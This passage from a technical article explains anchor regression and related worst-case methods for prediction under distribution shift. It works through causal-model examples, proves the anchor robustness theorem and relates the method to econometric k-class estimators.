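# Anchor regression and invariant-gradient methods for prediction under distribution shift

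## Worst-case prediction and causal models before 2018

Anchor regression and Distributional Robustness via Invariant Gradients (DRIG) are statistical methods for predicting an outcome from covariates when new data may differ from the training data, a difference called distribution shift. Both methods assume that one causal system generated all of the data, and both need training data that vary in some recorded way, for instance across hospitals, days or experiments. They use this variation to define a set of shifts, then choose the coefficients that minimise the largest error over that set. *Anchor regression* by Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2019), which had circulated since 2018, introduced the first method, and *Causality-oriented robustness* by Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023) introduced DRIG. Both methods combine two older lines of work, worst-case optimisation and causal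 inference.

Pneumonia detection is a well-documented example of the problem. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and tested them on X-rays from a third system in Indiana. The AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one (0.5 is a coin flip), was 0.931 on new X-rays from the two training systems and 0.815 in Indiana. Much of the gap seems to come from the networks using the hospital system to predict pneumonia. At Mount Sinai 34.2% of the X-rays were labeled as pneumonia, against 1.2% at the NIH, and a network could tell the two systems' images apart more than 99.9% of the time, partly from the metal tokens that technicians place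 in the corner of the picture. Ranking patients by hospital system alone gave an AUC of 0.861 across the two training systems, but it can't separate sick from healthy patients in Indiana, where all the X-rays come from one system.

Zech and colleagues then tested the explanation by resampling the training data to vary the pneumonia rates. With 5% pneumonia at both Mount Sinai and the NIH, the network scored 0.739 on test data from those two systems and 0.732 on data from Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the first score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its scores are imprecise, but the pattern is hard to explain otherwise.

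Commercial models have had similar trouble. The records company Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis warning model. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, pooled results from 11 outside sites and got 0.65, with individual sites ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. The second version is better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* gives AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 across four health systems, though variation between institutions is still high. The shifts themselves are easy to measure. Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift*, compared 48 time-varying measurements between pairs of intensive-care databases. In each pair, 18 to 29 of the measurements differed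 significantly in all four summary statistics examined. One network trained on an American database scored 0.676 on Swiss patients, while the same architecture trained on Swiss data scored 0.748. A hospital with plenty of its own records can retrain the model, so the problem is harder for hospitals that have none yet.

### Choosing the class of distributions

Let $X$ be the vector of covariates, $Y$ the outcome and $b$ a vector of coefficients, with all variables centred. The squared-error risk of $b$ under a distribution $F$ is

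$$R_F(b)=\mathbb{E}_F\big[(Y-X^\top b)^2\big].$$

Ordinary least squares minimises this risk under the training distribution. At the minimum, the gradient of the risk with respect to the coefficients is zero, so $\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[X(Y-X^\top b)]=0$ and the prediction errors are uncorrelated with every covariate. Least squares therefore uses every linear correlation in the training data, whatever its origin. This is the right policy if the new data come from the same distribution, but it also leads a model to treat a hospital's token as evidence of pneumonia.

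The minimax problem replaces the single distribution with a class $\mathcal F$ of distributions that the model might meet:

$$\min_b\ \max_{F\in\mathcal F}\ R_F(b).$$

If $\mathcal F$ contains only the training distribution, the solution is ordinary least squares. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the idea of optimizing for the worst case over a class of distributions to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who must choose a stock of papers knowing only the mean and variance of demand. The solution depends heavily on the choice of $\mathcal F$. With a small class it offers little protection, while with a very large one it guards against events that will never happen and predicts worse under ordinary conditions.

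One common choice is a ball: every distribution within some distance $\rho$ of the training distribution $P_0$. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describe each candidate distribution $Q$ by the weight $w$ that it gives a training case relative to $P_0$, and they measure its distance by an f-divergence, the average of $f(w)$ over the training distribution:

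$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[f(w)]\le\rho,$$

where $f$ is a convex function with $f(1)=0$. The weights average to 1, and the divergence measures how far they stray from it. The worst $Q$ in the ball puts extra weight on the cases with the largest errors. For a broad family of these divergences, Duchi and Namkoong show that the worst-case risk depends only on losses above a threshold, so the model works hardest on its hard cases. Nobody has to say which group a case belongs to.

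However, reweighting cannot create a case that had no chance of occurring in training, so increasing the radius never adds patients older than any in $P_0$. Balls in the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability mass has to move, can include such cases, but Duchi and Namkoong point out that the resulting problem is tractable only in restricted settings. They also offer heuristics for choosing $f$ and $\rho$, though they leave the choice as an open question.

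A deeper problem is that a ball does not distinguish between directions of shift. Suppose that a model has fifty covariates and that hospitals differ only in how they dose one drug. A ball wide enough to include a hospital with very different dosing also includes equally distant distributions in which the other forty-nine covariates move, or in which the relation between $X$ and $Y$ changes. Protecting against all of them makes the coefficients more conservative than the dosing differences require. Shen and colleagues make this objection and add that the problem is worst in high dimensions. The objection seems right wherever the training data carry labels for their sources, because those labels contain information about direction that the ball does not use. Without source labels, a ball may be the best available option.

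Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) does use the labels. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, take the training data to be a mixture of $m$ groups and let $\mathcal F$ contain every other mixture of the same groups. Here the groups are environments, meaning sets of data collected under the same conditions. A weighted average is never larger than its largest term, so

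$$\max_{q}\ \sum_{g=1}^m q_g R_g(b)=\max_{g} R_g(b),$$

where $R_g$ is the risk in group $g$ and the weights $q_g$ are non-negative and sum to one. Group DRO thus minimises the largest error among the training environments. The gains can be large. Sagawa and colleagues built a set of bird photographs in which waterbirds mostly appear against water, and trained networks under a strong penalty on the size of the weights. Accuracy on the worst group was 21.3% with ordinary training and 84.6% with group DRO.

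*Confidence Intervals for Maximin Effects in Inhomogeneous Large-Scale Data* (2015) describes an earlier related method, the maximin effect of Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2014), which maximises the smallest explained variance across groups. Explained variance excludes each group's irreducible noise, so a hospital with very noisy outcomes cannot dominate the result as it can in group DRO.

Mixtures only interpolate between the training groups. If the average dose is 0 in one training hospital and 1 in the other, every mixture has an average between 0 and 1, so a new hospital with an average of 2 falls outside the class. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) extends the class with a ball around each group. This covers some shifts within groups, but it again requires a radius and treats shifts in all directions alike. Neither mixtures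 nor balls provide a way to infer from the data that dosing differs between the training hospitals and extrapolate that it may differ by twice as much elsewhere.

### Shifts as interventions

Causal models provide a language for that extrapolation. A structural causal model is a set of equations that give each variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term. A small one has four variables. An arrow runs from $A$ to $X$ and another from $X$ to $Y$, while a fourth variable, $H$, sends one arrow to $X$ and one to $Y$. Let $X$ be the dose of a sedative, $Y$ the time a patient spends on a ventilator, $A$ the hospital's dosing policy and $H$ the severity of the illness, which nobody recorded. $H$ is a hidden confounder: an unmeasured variable that influences both the covariate and the outcome. Rothenhäusler and colleagues use these equations for the same diagram:

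$$X=A+H+\varepsilon_X,\qquad Y=X+2H+\varepsilon_Y .$$

$A$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and $H$, $\varepsilon_X$ and $\varepsilon_Y$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The causal parameter is the coefficient of $X$ in the equation for $Y$, which is 1 here. The variance of $X$ is 3 and its covariance with $Y$ is 5, so the least-squares slope is $5/3$. It is larger than the causal parameter because a high dose is also a sign of a severe illness.

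An intervention changes one or more equations and leaves the rest alone. The textbook kind fixes a variable at a chosen value. A milder kind, the shift, adds an amount to an equation and lets the effect spread to everything downstream. Suppose a new hospital has the dosing policy $v$, so that $X=v+H+\varepsilon_X$ there while the equation for $Y$ stands. The prediction error of a coefficient $b$ is then

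$$Y-bX=(1-b)\,v+(3-b)\,H+(1-b)\,\varepsilon_X+\varepsilon_Y,$$

and its mean square is $(1-b)^2v^2+(3-b)^2+(1-b)^2+1$. At $b=1$ the shift drops out and the error is 5 in every hospital. At any other value the error grows with $v^2$.

| Coefficient | $v=0$ | $v=1$ | $v=1.8$ | $v=2$ | $v=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (causal parameter) | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 5/3 (least squares) | 3.22 | 3.67 | 4.66 | 5.00 | 14.33 |
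| 1.38 | 3.76 | 3.91 | 4.24 | 4.35 | 7.41 |

In the training hospitals, where $v^2=1$, the causal parameter predicts markedly worse than least squares because using it discards useful information about severity that the dose carries. It predicts better than least squares only when the shift is more than twice the size of those in training. At $v=1.8$, the best coefficient is 1.38, which lies between the causal and least-squares coefficients.

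The argument does not depend on these numbers. Let $Y=X^\top b^*+\eta$, where $b^*$ is the causal parameter and $\eta$ collects the hidden confounder and the noise of $Y$. A shift of $X$ alone does not change $\eta$, so the risk of $b^*$ is $\mathbb{E}[\eta^2]$ under every such shift. For any other $b$, the error contains the extra term $(b^*-b)^\top X$, which a strong enough shift of $X$ can make arbitrarily large. Over all shifts of $X$, only $b^*$ has a finite worst-case risk, so it is the minimax solution. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (Bühlmann, 2020) gives the conditions for this kind of result: the environment must not act directly on $Y$, and it must not change the mechanism that leads from $X$ to $Y$. Bühlmann credits the economist Trygve Haavelmo with observing in 1943 that causal relations stay invariant when other parts of a system change.

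The first condition is important in medicine. If the new hospital takes sicker patients, the shift is in $H$. Adding $t$ to $H$ in the example, with $v=0$, raises the mean squared error of the causal parameter by $4t^2$ and that of least squares by only $\tfrac{16}{9}t^2$. The causal parameter already has the larger error before the shift, so the gap widens as the shift grows. Rothenhäusler and colleagues report the same ordering in a simulation with a shifted confounder. The causal parameter is therefore a poor default for prediction, because it protects against unlimited shifts of one kind but can do badly under another.

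### Finding the causal parameter

Even where the causal parameter is the right target, least squares cannot recover it in the presence of $H$. Economists have long used instrumental variables to address this problem. An instrument is an observed variable that changes $X$, is independent of $H$, and affects $Y$ only through $X$. $A$ is an instrument in the example. Two-stage least squares first regresses $X$ on $A$, then regresses $Y$ on the predicted values of $X$. The predicted value of $X$ is $A$, and since $Y=A+3H+\varepsilon_X+\varepsilon_Y$, the second slope is 1. $H$ does not bias this slope because it is independent of $A$.

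The requirements are hard to meet when the instrument is a hospital label. Hospitals differ in how sick their patients are, which breaks the label's independence from $H$. The number of environments must also exceed the number of covariates, as Shen and colleagues note, because $m$ hospitals give only $m-1$ independent differences in means. A linear model with the 48 measurements that Tranchellini and colleagues compared would need at least 49 hospitals.

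Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned Haavelmo's observation around. Invariant causal prediction, which reached journal publication in 2016, searches data from several environments for relations that stay the same and takes invariance as evidence of causation. For each subset $S$ of the covariates, it tests whether the regression of $Y$ on that subset has the same coefficients and the same error distribution in every environment. It then keeps only the covariates that belong to every accepted subset. If $S^*$ is the true set of direct causes and each test wrongly rejects with probability at most $\alpha$, the output $\hat S$ satisfies

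$$P(\hat S\subseteq S^*)\ \ge\ 1-\alpha .$$

The result follows because the true set $S^*$ passes its own test with probability at least $1-\alpha$, and when it passes, the intersection of all accepted sets is a subset of $S^*$. Users do not need to know which variables the environments disturbed, as long as $Y$ was not one of them.

The guarantee covers only false claims, so the method can still miss true causes. With a single environment, or with environments that are too alike, the empty set is also invariant and the method returns nothing. Hidden confounders invalidate the basic test because a regression on the true causes no longer recovers their coefficients. Peters and colleagues give a weaker test that keeps the guarantee in one class of models with hidden confounders, but it is harder to compute. A cautious list of causes is of limited help to a hospital that wants a usable prediction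 under moderate shifts.

### A penalty that equals a worst case

Minimax problems look hard to compute, since each candidate $b$ needs its own search for the worst distribution. Sometimes the search has a closed form. The simplest case, which Rothenhäusler and colleagues take from the literature on measurement error, supposes that the new data record $X+\xi$ in place of $X$. The errors $\xi_k$ have mean zero and are independent of one another and of $X$ and $Y$. Expanding the square gives

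$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-(X+\xi)^\top b)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[(Y-X^\top b)^2\big]+\sum_k \mathbb{E}[\xi_k^2]\,b_k^2,$$

because the cross terms average to zero. Now let $\mathcal F$ contain all measurement errors with $\mathbb{E}[\xi_k^2]\le\lambda$. The worst of them has every variance equal to $\lambda$, whatever $b$ is, and so

$$\min_b\max_{F\in\mathcal F}R_F(b)=\min_b\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[(Y-X^\top b)^2\big]+\lambda\sum_k b_k^2\Big\}.$$

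The right-hand side is ridge regression, a standard method for keeping a model from fitting noise. A method's robustness set is the set of distributions over which it minimises the worst-case loss. Here the penalty is exactly the amount that the worst case over this set adds to the loss, and $\lambda$ determines the set's size. Other common penalties, including the lasso, can be interpreted similarly.

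Ridge regression protects against errors in the recorded dose, but a hospital with a new dosing policy needs protection against changes in the dose itself. In the sedative example, the ridge coefficient is $5/(3+\lambda)$, which reaches the causal value of 1 at $\lambda=2$ and then continues towards 0. Shrinking towards 0 makes sense for measurement error because a recording error doesn't affect the patient, so the model should rely less on the records the less accurate they are. A real change in dose does affect $Y$, so the coefficient that protects against it should move from $5/3$ towards 1 and stop there. Anchor regression does this by penalising the part of the prediction error that $A$ can explain.

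## Anchor regression: the estimator and its exact guarantee

An anchor is an observed variable $A$ that causes variation in the training data and is not caused by $X$, $Y$ or $H$. It may be a hospital label, a date or an experimental batch. The method needs $A$ only during training, since predictions for new patients use $X$ alone. We write $P_AZ$ for the best linear prediction of a variable $Z$ from $A$. When $A$ is a set of hospital labels, $P_AZ$ is the average of $Z$ in the patient's hospital, and $Z-P_AZ$ is the patient's deviation from that average.

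Rothenhäusler and colleagues split the prediction error $Y-X^\top b$ into these two parts and weight them differently. For a penalty strength $\gamma$, the anchor regression coefficients are

$$b^\gamma=\arg\min_b\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[\big((\mathrm{Id}-P_A)(Y-X^\top b)\big)^2\big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[\big(P_A(Y-X^\top b)\big)^2\big]\Big\},$$

where $\mathrm{Id}$ leaves a variable unchanged. The first term measures the errors that $A$ cannot explain and the second measures those that it can. Suppose a model predicts two days too few on the ventilator for every patient at one hospital, and two days too many at another of the same size. The average error is zero, but the second term is $4\gamma$. With environment labels as anchors, then, the method penalises differences between the environments' mean residuals, as *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive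 Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) describes it.

Three values of $\gamma$ give familiar estimators. The two parts of the error are uncorrelated, so at $\gamma=1$ they add up to the ordinary mean squared error and the solution is least squares. At $\gamma=0$ the second term disappears, which leaves partialling out, where $X$ and $Y$ are each regressed on $A$ and the residuals of $Y$ are then regressed on those of $X$. With hospital labels, this compares patients only with others in the same hospital. As $\gamma$ goes to infinity the second term dominates, so the coefficients must minimise the mean squared difference between $P_AY$ and $(P_AX)^\top b$, as in the second stage of two-stage least squares.

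Anchor regression, unlike two-stage least squares, does not need more environments than covariates. At any finite $\gamma\ge 1$, the objective still includes the ordinary squared error, which determines whatever the anchors leave undetermined. Jakobsen and Peters (2020), in *Distributional robustness of K-class estimators and the PULSE*, point out that the estimator is well defined even with fewer anchors than covariates, provided that the covariates are not collinear. In the limit of infinite $\gamma$, if many coefficient vectors make the second term zero, the method selects the one with the smallest ordinary squared error.

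### Least squares on exaggerated data

The estimator is easy to compute. Let $\mathbf X$ and $\mathbf Y$ hold the training observations, centred, and let $\Pi_{\mathbf A}$ be the matrix that replaces each column by its fitted values from a regression on the anchors. Now multiply the fitted values by $\sqrt\gamma$ and leave the remainders as they are:

$$\tilde{\mathbf X}=\mathbf X+(\sqrt\gamma-1)\,\Pi_{\mathbf A}\mathbf X,\qquad \tilde{\mathbf Y}=\mathbf Y+(\sqrt\gamma-1)\,\Pi_{\mathbf A}\mathbf Y .$$

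Ordinary least squares of $\tilde{\mathbf Y}$ on $\tilde{\mathbf X}$ gives $\hat b^\gamma$. The two pieces of each column are orthogonal, so the squared error has no cross term and $\sqrt\gamma$ becomes $\gamma$ in the objective. If the average dose is 1 above the overall mean at one hospital and 1 below it at another, then with $\gamma=4$ the transformed averages are 2 above and 2 below. Each patient's deviation from the hospital average does not change. The differences between hospital averages are therefore twice as large in the transformed data as in the real data, for every variable.

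Any linear regression software can fit the transformed data, and a lasso can be used in the same way when covariates outnumber patients. Rothenhäusler and colleagues warn that the software's standard errors and p-values for the transformed regression are not valid, because of possible confounding. They also warn that if hospitals differ greatly in size, a few large ones can dominate the penalty, so they usually advise giving each hospital equal weight.

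The anchor penalty protects against a difference between the training population and a future one, which remains however many patients the training hospitals contribute. The need for it therefore doesn't fade as data accumulate, unlike the need for ridge and lasso penalties, which usually protect against noise in a finite sample.

### From the penalty to the worst case

So far nothing has required a causal model. The guarantee does require one, and Rothenhäusler and colleagues use a linear structural causal model that stacks the covariates, the outcome and the hidden variables in one vector:

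$$L=(X,Y,H)^\top,\qquad L=\mathbf BL+\varepsilon+\mathbf MA .$$

The matrix $\mathbf B$ contains the direct effects of these variables on one another, and $\varepsilon$ is a vector of noise with mean zero, independent of $A$. The shift matrix $\mathbf M$ contains the direct effects of the anchors. Its rows for $Y$ and $H$ may be non-zero, so $A$ does not have to be an instrument. Nobody needs to know $\mathbf B$ or $\mathbf M$. (The next section examines how much these assumptions demand.)

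In the new data, a shift $v$ takes the place of $\mathbf MA$, while $\mathbf B$ and the distribution of $\varepsilon$ stay the same. Write $\mathbb E_v$ for averages under that shift. The first theorem of the paper states that for every coefficient vector $b$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[\big((\mathrm{Id}-P_A)(Y-X^\top b)\big)^2\big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[\big(P_A(Y-X^\top b)\big)^2\big]=\sup_{v\in C^\gamma}\mathbb{E}_v\big[(Y-X^\top b)^2\big],$$

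$$C^\gamma=\big\{v:\ vv^\top\preceq\gamma\,\mathbf M\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[AA^\top]\,\mathbf M^\top\big\}.$$

For symmetric matrices $U$ and $V$, the notation $U\preceq V$ means that $a^\top Ua\le a^\top Va$ for every vector $a$. The left-hand side is the anchor objective, which an analyst can compute from training data. The right-hand side is the worst error over the robustness set $C^\gamma$. The proof takes four steps.

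**Write the error as one linear combination.** Assume that $\mathrm{Id}-\mathbf B$ is invertible, which always holds if the causal graph has no cycles. Solving the model gives $(X,Y,H)^\top=(\mathrm{Id}-\mathbf B)^{-1}(\varepsilon+\mathbf MA)$. The prediction error $Y-X^\top b$ is a linear combination of the entries on the left, so there is a vector $w$, which depends only on $b$ and $\mathbf B$, with

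$$Y-X^\top b=w^\top(\varepsilon+\mathbf MA).$$

Each entry of $w$ is how much the prediction error changes when one unit is added to the corresponding equation, including any effects through other variables. In the sedative example, $w=(1-b,\ 1,\ 3-b)^\top$ for the equations of $X$, $Y$ and $H$.

**Expand the error in the new data.** There the error is $w^\top(\varepsilon+v)$. Squaring and averaging gives $\mathbb E[(w^\top\varepsilon)^2]+2\,\mathbb E[w^\top\varepsilon]\,w^\top v+(w^\top v)^2$. The middle term is zero because the noise has mean zero, so

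$$\mathbb{E}_v\big[(Y-X^\top b)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(w^\top\varepsilon)^2\big]+(w^\top v)^2 .$$

Only the last term depends on the shift.

**Find the largest $(w^\top v)^2$.** Let $S=\mathbf M\,\mathbb E_{\text{train}}[AA^\top]\,\mathbf M^\top$. For any $v$ in $C^\gamma$, the definition of the set gives $(w^\top v)^2=w^\top vv^\top w\le\gamma\,w^\top Sw$. The bound is tight. If $w^\top Sw>0$, take

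$$v^*=\sqrt\gamma\,\frac{Sw}{\sqrt{w^\top Sw}} .$$

Then $(w^\top v^*)^2=\gamma\,w^\top Sw$. The vector $v^*$ belongs to the set because the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives $(a^\top v^*)^2=\gamma(a^\top Sw)^2/(w^\top Sw)\le\gamma\,a^\top Sa$ for every $a$. If $w^\top Sw=0$, no shift in the set changes the error.

Since $\varepsilon$ has mean zero and is independent of $A$, the part of the training error that $A$ explains is $w^\top\mathbf MA$, and the remainder is $w^\top\varepsilon$. Their mean squares are $w^\top Sw$ and $\mathbb E[(w^\top\varepsilon)^2]$. Substituting these mean squares into the worst case from the previous steps gives the anchor objective, which completes the proof.

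The last step shows why we can compute a worst case over shifts of hidden variables. The unknown matrices and the unmeasured $H$ affect the worst case only through $w^\top Sw$, which we can measure in the training data as the mean squared error that $A$ explains. The equality holds for any $b$, not just the minimiser, so a hospital group that has an old linear risk score, the outcomes and the hospital labels can compute the score's worst-case error over $C^\gamma$ without refitting it.

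The shift can differ between patients. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove the same equality for random shifts uncorrelated with $\varepsilon$, with $\mathbb E[vv^\top]$ in place of $vv^\top$. In that version, $v=\mathbf MA$ belongs to $C^1$, so the robustness set contains the training distribution whenever $\gamma\ge1$. Learning from changes in the noise variance between environments required a different method, DRIG.

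### Size, shape and span of the robustness set

The condition $vv^\top\preceq\gamma S$ means that in any direction, the squared shift is at most $\gamma$ times the mean square of the training shifts in that direction. The largest allowed shift grows with the square root of $\gamma$, so $\gamma=4$ covers shifts up to twice as large as the typical training shift, and $\gamma=25$ up to five times as large.

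The training data determine the shape of $C^\gamma$. If the hospitals' dosing policies differ greatly and their patients' ages hardly at all, $C^\gamma$ allows large shifts in dose and small ones in age. This answers the earlier objection to balls of distributions. It also means that the analyst can choose the directions of the shifts only by choosing the anchors. For example, using a hospital label as the anchor protects against differences between hospitals, and using a calendar date protects against drift over time.

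The strictest limit on the guarantee is the span of the columns of $\mathbf M$. Every shift in $C^\gamma$ lies in this span, so even a very large $\gamma$ gives no protection against shifts in a direction in which the training data never varied. With ten hospitals, for example, the span has at most nine dimensions.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues illustrate shape and span with two small systems, each with two covariates and a hidden confounder. In the first, two uncorrelated anchors with variance 1 act on the system, one on both $X_1$ and $H$ (with effects 1 and 2) and the other on $X_1$ only. Let $v_1$ be the shift of $X_1$ and $v_4$ the shift of $H$. At $\gamma=1$ the robustness set is the tilted ellipse

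$$\Big(v_1-\frac{v_4}{2}\Big)^2+\frac{v_4^2}{4}\le1 .$$

As $\gamma$ grows, the ellipse eventually covers every combination of shifts in $X_1$ and $H$. In the second system, which has only the first anchor, the ellipse collapses to a line segment on which $v_4=2v_1$ and $|v_1|\le1$, and a larger $\gamma$ only lengthens it. In hospital terms, the training hospitals that gave one unit more of the drug always had patients who were two units sicker. A new hospital with the higher dose and ordinary patients is outside the set at every $\gamma$.

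Adding an anchor for a change that the new data will never undergo makes the coefficients more conservative without benefit, because it enlarges the set of shifts the estimator protects against.

### The sedative example

In the sedative example, the dosing policy is $A=\pm1$, the dose is $X=A+H+\varepsilon_X$ and the time on the ventilator is $Y=X+2H+\varepsilon_Y$. The prediction error in training is

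$$Y-bX=(1-b)A+(3-b)H+(1-b)\varepsilon_X+\varepsilon_Y .$$

$A$ explains the first term and none of the others. All four variables on the right have variance 1, so the anchor objective is

$$(3-b)^2+(1-b)^2+1+\gamma(1-b)^2 .$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $(3-b)+(1+\gamma)(1-b)=0$, and therefore

$$b^\gamma=1+\frac{2}{2+\gamma}.$$

The coefficient starts at 2, equals $5/3$ at $\gamma=1$ and approaches the causal value of 1 without going past it. Here $\mathbf M=(1,0,0)^\top$, so $C^\gamma$ contains the shifts of $X$ with $v^2\le\gamma$. The table gives the mean squared error when a new hospital shifts the dose by $v$.

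| Penalty strength | Coefficient | $v=0$ | $v=1.8$ | $v=\sqrt5\approx2.24$ | $v=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (partialling out) | 2 | 3.00 | 6.24 | 8.00 | 19.00 |
| 1 (least squares) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 4.66 | 5.44 | 10.33 |
| 5 | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.28 | 4.43 | 5.33 |
| ∞ (two-stage least squares) | 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The column for $v=\sqrt5$ shows the worst case over $C^5$, since the errors never fall as $|v|$ increases. The theorem implies that the coefficient for $\gamma=5$ has the lowest error in that column of all possible coefficients, and it does have the lowest of these four. Partialling out is best if the new hospital follows the average policy. Least squares is minimax for $|v|\le1$, so it already protects against shifts as large as those in training. The causal parameter is minimax when the shift has no bound.

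When nothing shifts, anchor regression at $\gamma=5$ has about 25% higher error than least squares, while the causal parameter has 55% higher error. Anchor regression has lower error than least squares once $|v|$ exceeds about 1.5. The causal parameter has lower error than anchor regression only when $v^2>2\gamma+2$, which for $\gamma=5$ means a shift larger than about 3.5. Anchor regression therefore still predicts better than the causal parameter well outside the set of shifts for which it is optimal, but this is a feature of the example that the theorem does not cover.

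The coefficient 1.38, which was best for $v=1.8$ in the previous section, is the anchor regression solution with $\gamma=1.8^2=3.24$. An analyst who knew the size of the coming shift could choose $\gamma$ this way, but analysts usually don't know it.

### When the hidden confounder shifts

In a second example the hospitals differ in how sick their patients are, and the dose follows the severity. Rothenhäusler and colleagues use the equations

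$$H=A+\varepsilon_H,\qquad X=H+\varepsilon_X,\qquad Y=X+2H+\varepsilon_Y,$$

again with $A=\pm1$ and noise of variance 1. The causal parameter is still 1. $A$ is no longer an instrument, because it affects $Y$ through $H$ as well as through $X$. In a new hospital the average severity is $t$, so that $H=t+\varepsilon_H$ there.

The prediction error is now $(3-b)H+(1-b)\varepsilon_X+\varepsilon_Y$, and the anchor objective is $(1+\gamma)(3-b)^2+(1-b)^2+1$. Its minimiser is

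$$b^\gamma=3-\frac{2}{2+\gamma},$$

which gives 2, 2.33, 2.71 and 3 for $\gamma=0$, 1, 5 and infinity. The penalty moves the coefficient away from the causal parameter, and this is the correct thing to do. A hospital whose patients are one unit sicker gives one unit more of the drug, and its patients spend three units longer on the ventilator, one because of the dose and two because of the illness. A coefficient of 3 tracks that relation.

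| Coefficient | Mean squared error | At $t=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (causal parameter) | $5+4t^2$ | 21.00 |
| 2 ($\gamma=0$) | $3+t^2$ | 7.00 |
| 2.33 ($\gamma=1$) | $3.22+0.44t^2$ | 5.00 |
| 2.71 ($\gamma=5$) | $4.02+0.08t^2$ | 4.35 |
| 3 ($\gamma=\infty$) | $5$ | 5.00 |

Rothenhäusler and colleagues plot the errors of the causal parameter, partialling out, least squares and anchor regression with $\gamma=5$ against $t$. The causal parameter has the largest error at every value of $t$, even at $t=0$. The other three error curves match those of the first example exactly, though the coefficients move in opposite directions.

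The same formula works for both systems because it doesn't require knowing which variable the anchor disturbed. It uses the ratio between the hospitals' differences in $Y$ and their differences in $X$. That ratio is 1 when only the dosing policy varies and 3 when severity varies, and increasing $\gamma$ moves the coefficient towards it. However, the new hospital must differ from the training hospitals in the same way that those hospitals differed from one another. Suppose an analyst trains on the first system, where only policy varies, and the new hospital then takes sicker patients. A shift of $t$ in $H$ adds $(3-b)^2t^2$ to the error, which is $1.78t^2$ for least squares and $2.94t^2$ for $\gamma=5$, so the penalty makes the predictions worse.

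The coefficients that the theorem identifies as best for a set of shifts can still predict poorly. If hospitals change $Y$ directly, say by discharging patients earlier, without changing $X$, then no choice of $b$ can reduce the error that $A$ explains. The penalty is then the same for every $b$, so anchor regression returns the least-squares coefficients. The equality in the theorem still holds, but the worst-case error grows with $\gamma$.

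### An older formula from econometrics

Econometricians had been using estimators of this form since the late 1950s, when Henri Theil and A. L. Nagar introduced the k-class for estimating causal parameters with instruments. In the notation of Londschien (2025), in *A statistician's guide to weak-instrument-robust inference in instrumental variables regression*, a k-class estimator with parameter $\kappa$ minimises

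$$\kappa\,\|\Pi_{\mathbf A}(\mathbf Y-\mathbf Xb)\|^2+(1-\kappa)\,\|\mathbf Y-\mathbf Xb\|^2 .$$

Here $\kappa=0$ is least squares and $\kappa=1$ is two-stage least squares. For $\kappa<1$, dividing by $1-\kappa$ leaves the minimiser unchanged and turns the weight on the first term into $\kappa/(1-\kappa)$. The anchor objective, written as ordinary squared error plus an extra penalty, puts the weight $\gamma-1$ on that term. The two agree when

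$$\kappa=\frac{\gamma-1}{\gamma},\qquad\text{or}\qquad\gamma=\frac{1}{1-\kappa},$$

so $\gamma=5$ corresponds to $\kappa=0.8$. Londschien writes that the inventors of anchor regression were unaware of the k-class when they proposed it, and Rothenhäusler and colleagues credit Martin Emil Jakobsen with noticing the match.

The k-class also includes estimators with $\kappa>1$, which don't correspond to any positive $\gamma$. Limited-information maximum likelihood (LIML), a standard alternative to two-stage least squares, has $\kappa>1$ whenever there are more instruments than covariates. Londschien applies the main k-class estimators to a well-known dataset on 3,010 young American men, whose instruments include whether each man lived near a college. The coefficient of years of education on log hourly wages is 0.073 with least squares, 0.145 with two-stage least squares and 0.172 with LIML. As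 $\gamma$ increases, anchor regression would move from the least squares estimate to the two-stage least squares estimate.

The purposes differ more than the formulas. An econometrician who wants the effect of education needs $\kappa$ to approach 1 as the sample grows, since a k-class estimator with a fixed $\kappa$ below 1 generally does not converge to the causal parameter. By that standard, a fixed $\kappa$ of 0.8 is simply a biased choice. Jakobsen and Peters show what it is good for. For any fixed $\kappa$ from 0 up to but not including 1, the estimator converges to the coefficients with the smallest worst-case prediction error over interventions that set $A$ to a random vector $a$ with

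$$\mathbb E[aa^\top]\preceq\frac{1}{1-\kappa}\,\mathbb E_{\text{train}}[AA^\top].$$

This is the anchor guarantee with the shift expressed through $A$. Their theorem extends it by allowing the model to use some of the anchors as predictors alongside $X$. The theorem holds even when the data cannot identify the causal parameter, but it does not cover a $\kappa$ computed from the data, so it gives no guarantee for LIML. *Distributionally Robust Instrumental Variables Estimation* (2024) gives the same interpretation from the econometric side, in which k-class estimators are optimal for prediction under bounded shifts and the instrumental-variables estimator is the special case of unbounded shifts.

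### Prediction and causal estimation as separate aims

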